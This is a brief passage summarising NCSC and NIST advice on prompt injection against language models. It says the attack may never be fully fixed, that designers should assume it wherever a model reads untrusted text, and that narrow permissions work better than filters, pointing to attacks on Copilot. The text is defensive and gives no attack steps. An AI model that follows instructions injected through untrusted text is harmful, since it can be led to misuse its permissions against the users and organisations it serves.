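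The NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and advised companies to limit the damage a misled model can do. In its 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST advised designers to assume that injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text. Both recommendations favour narrow permissions over filters, and the attacks on Copilot support this approach.
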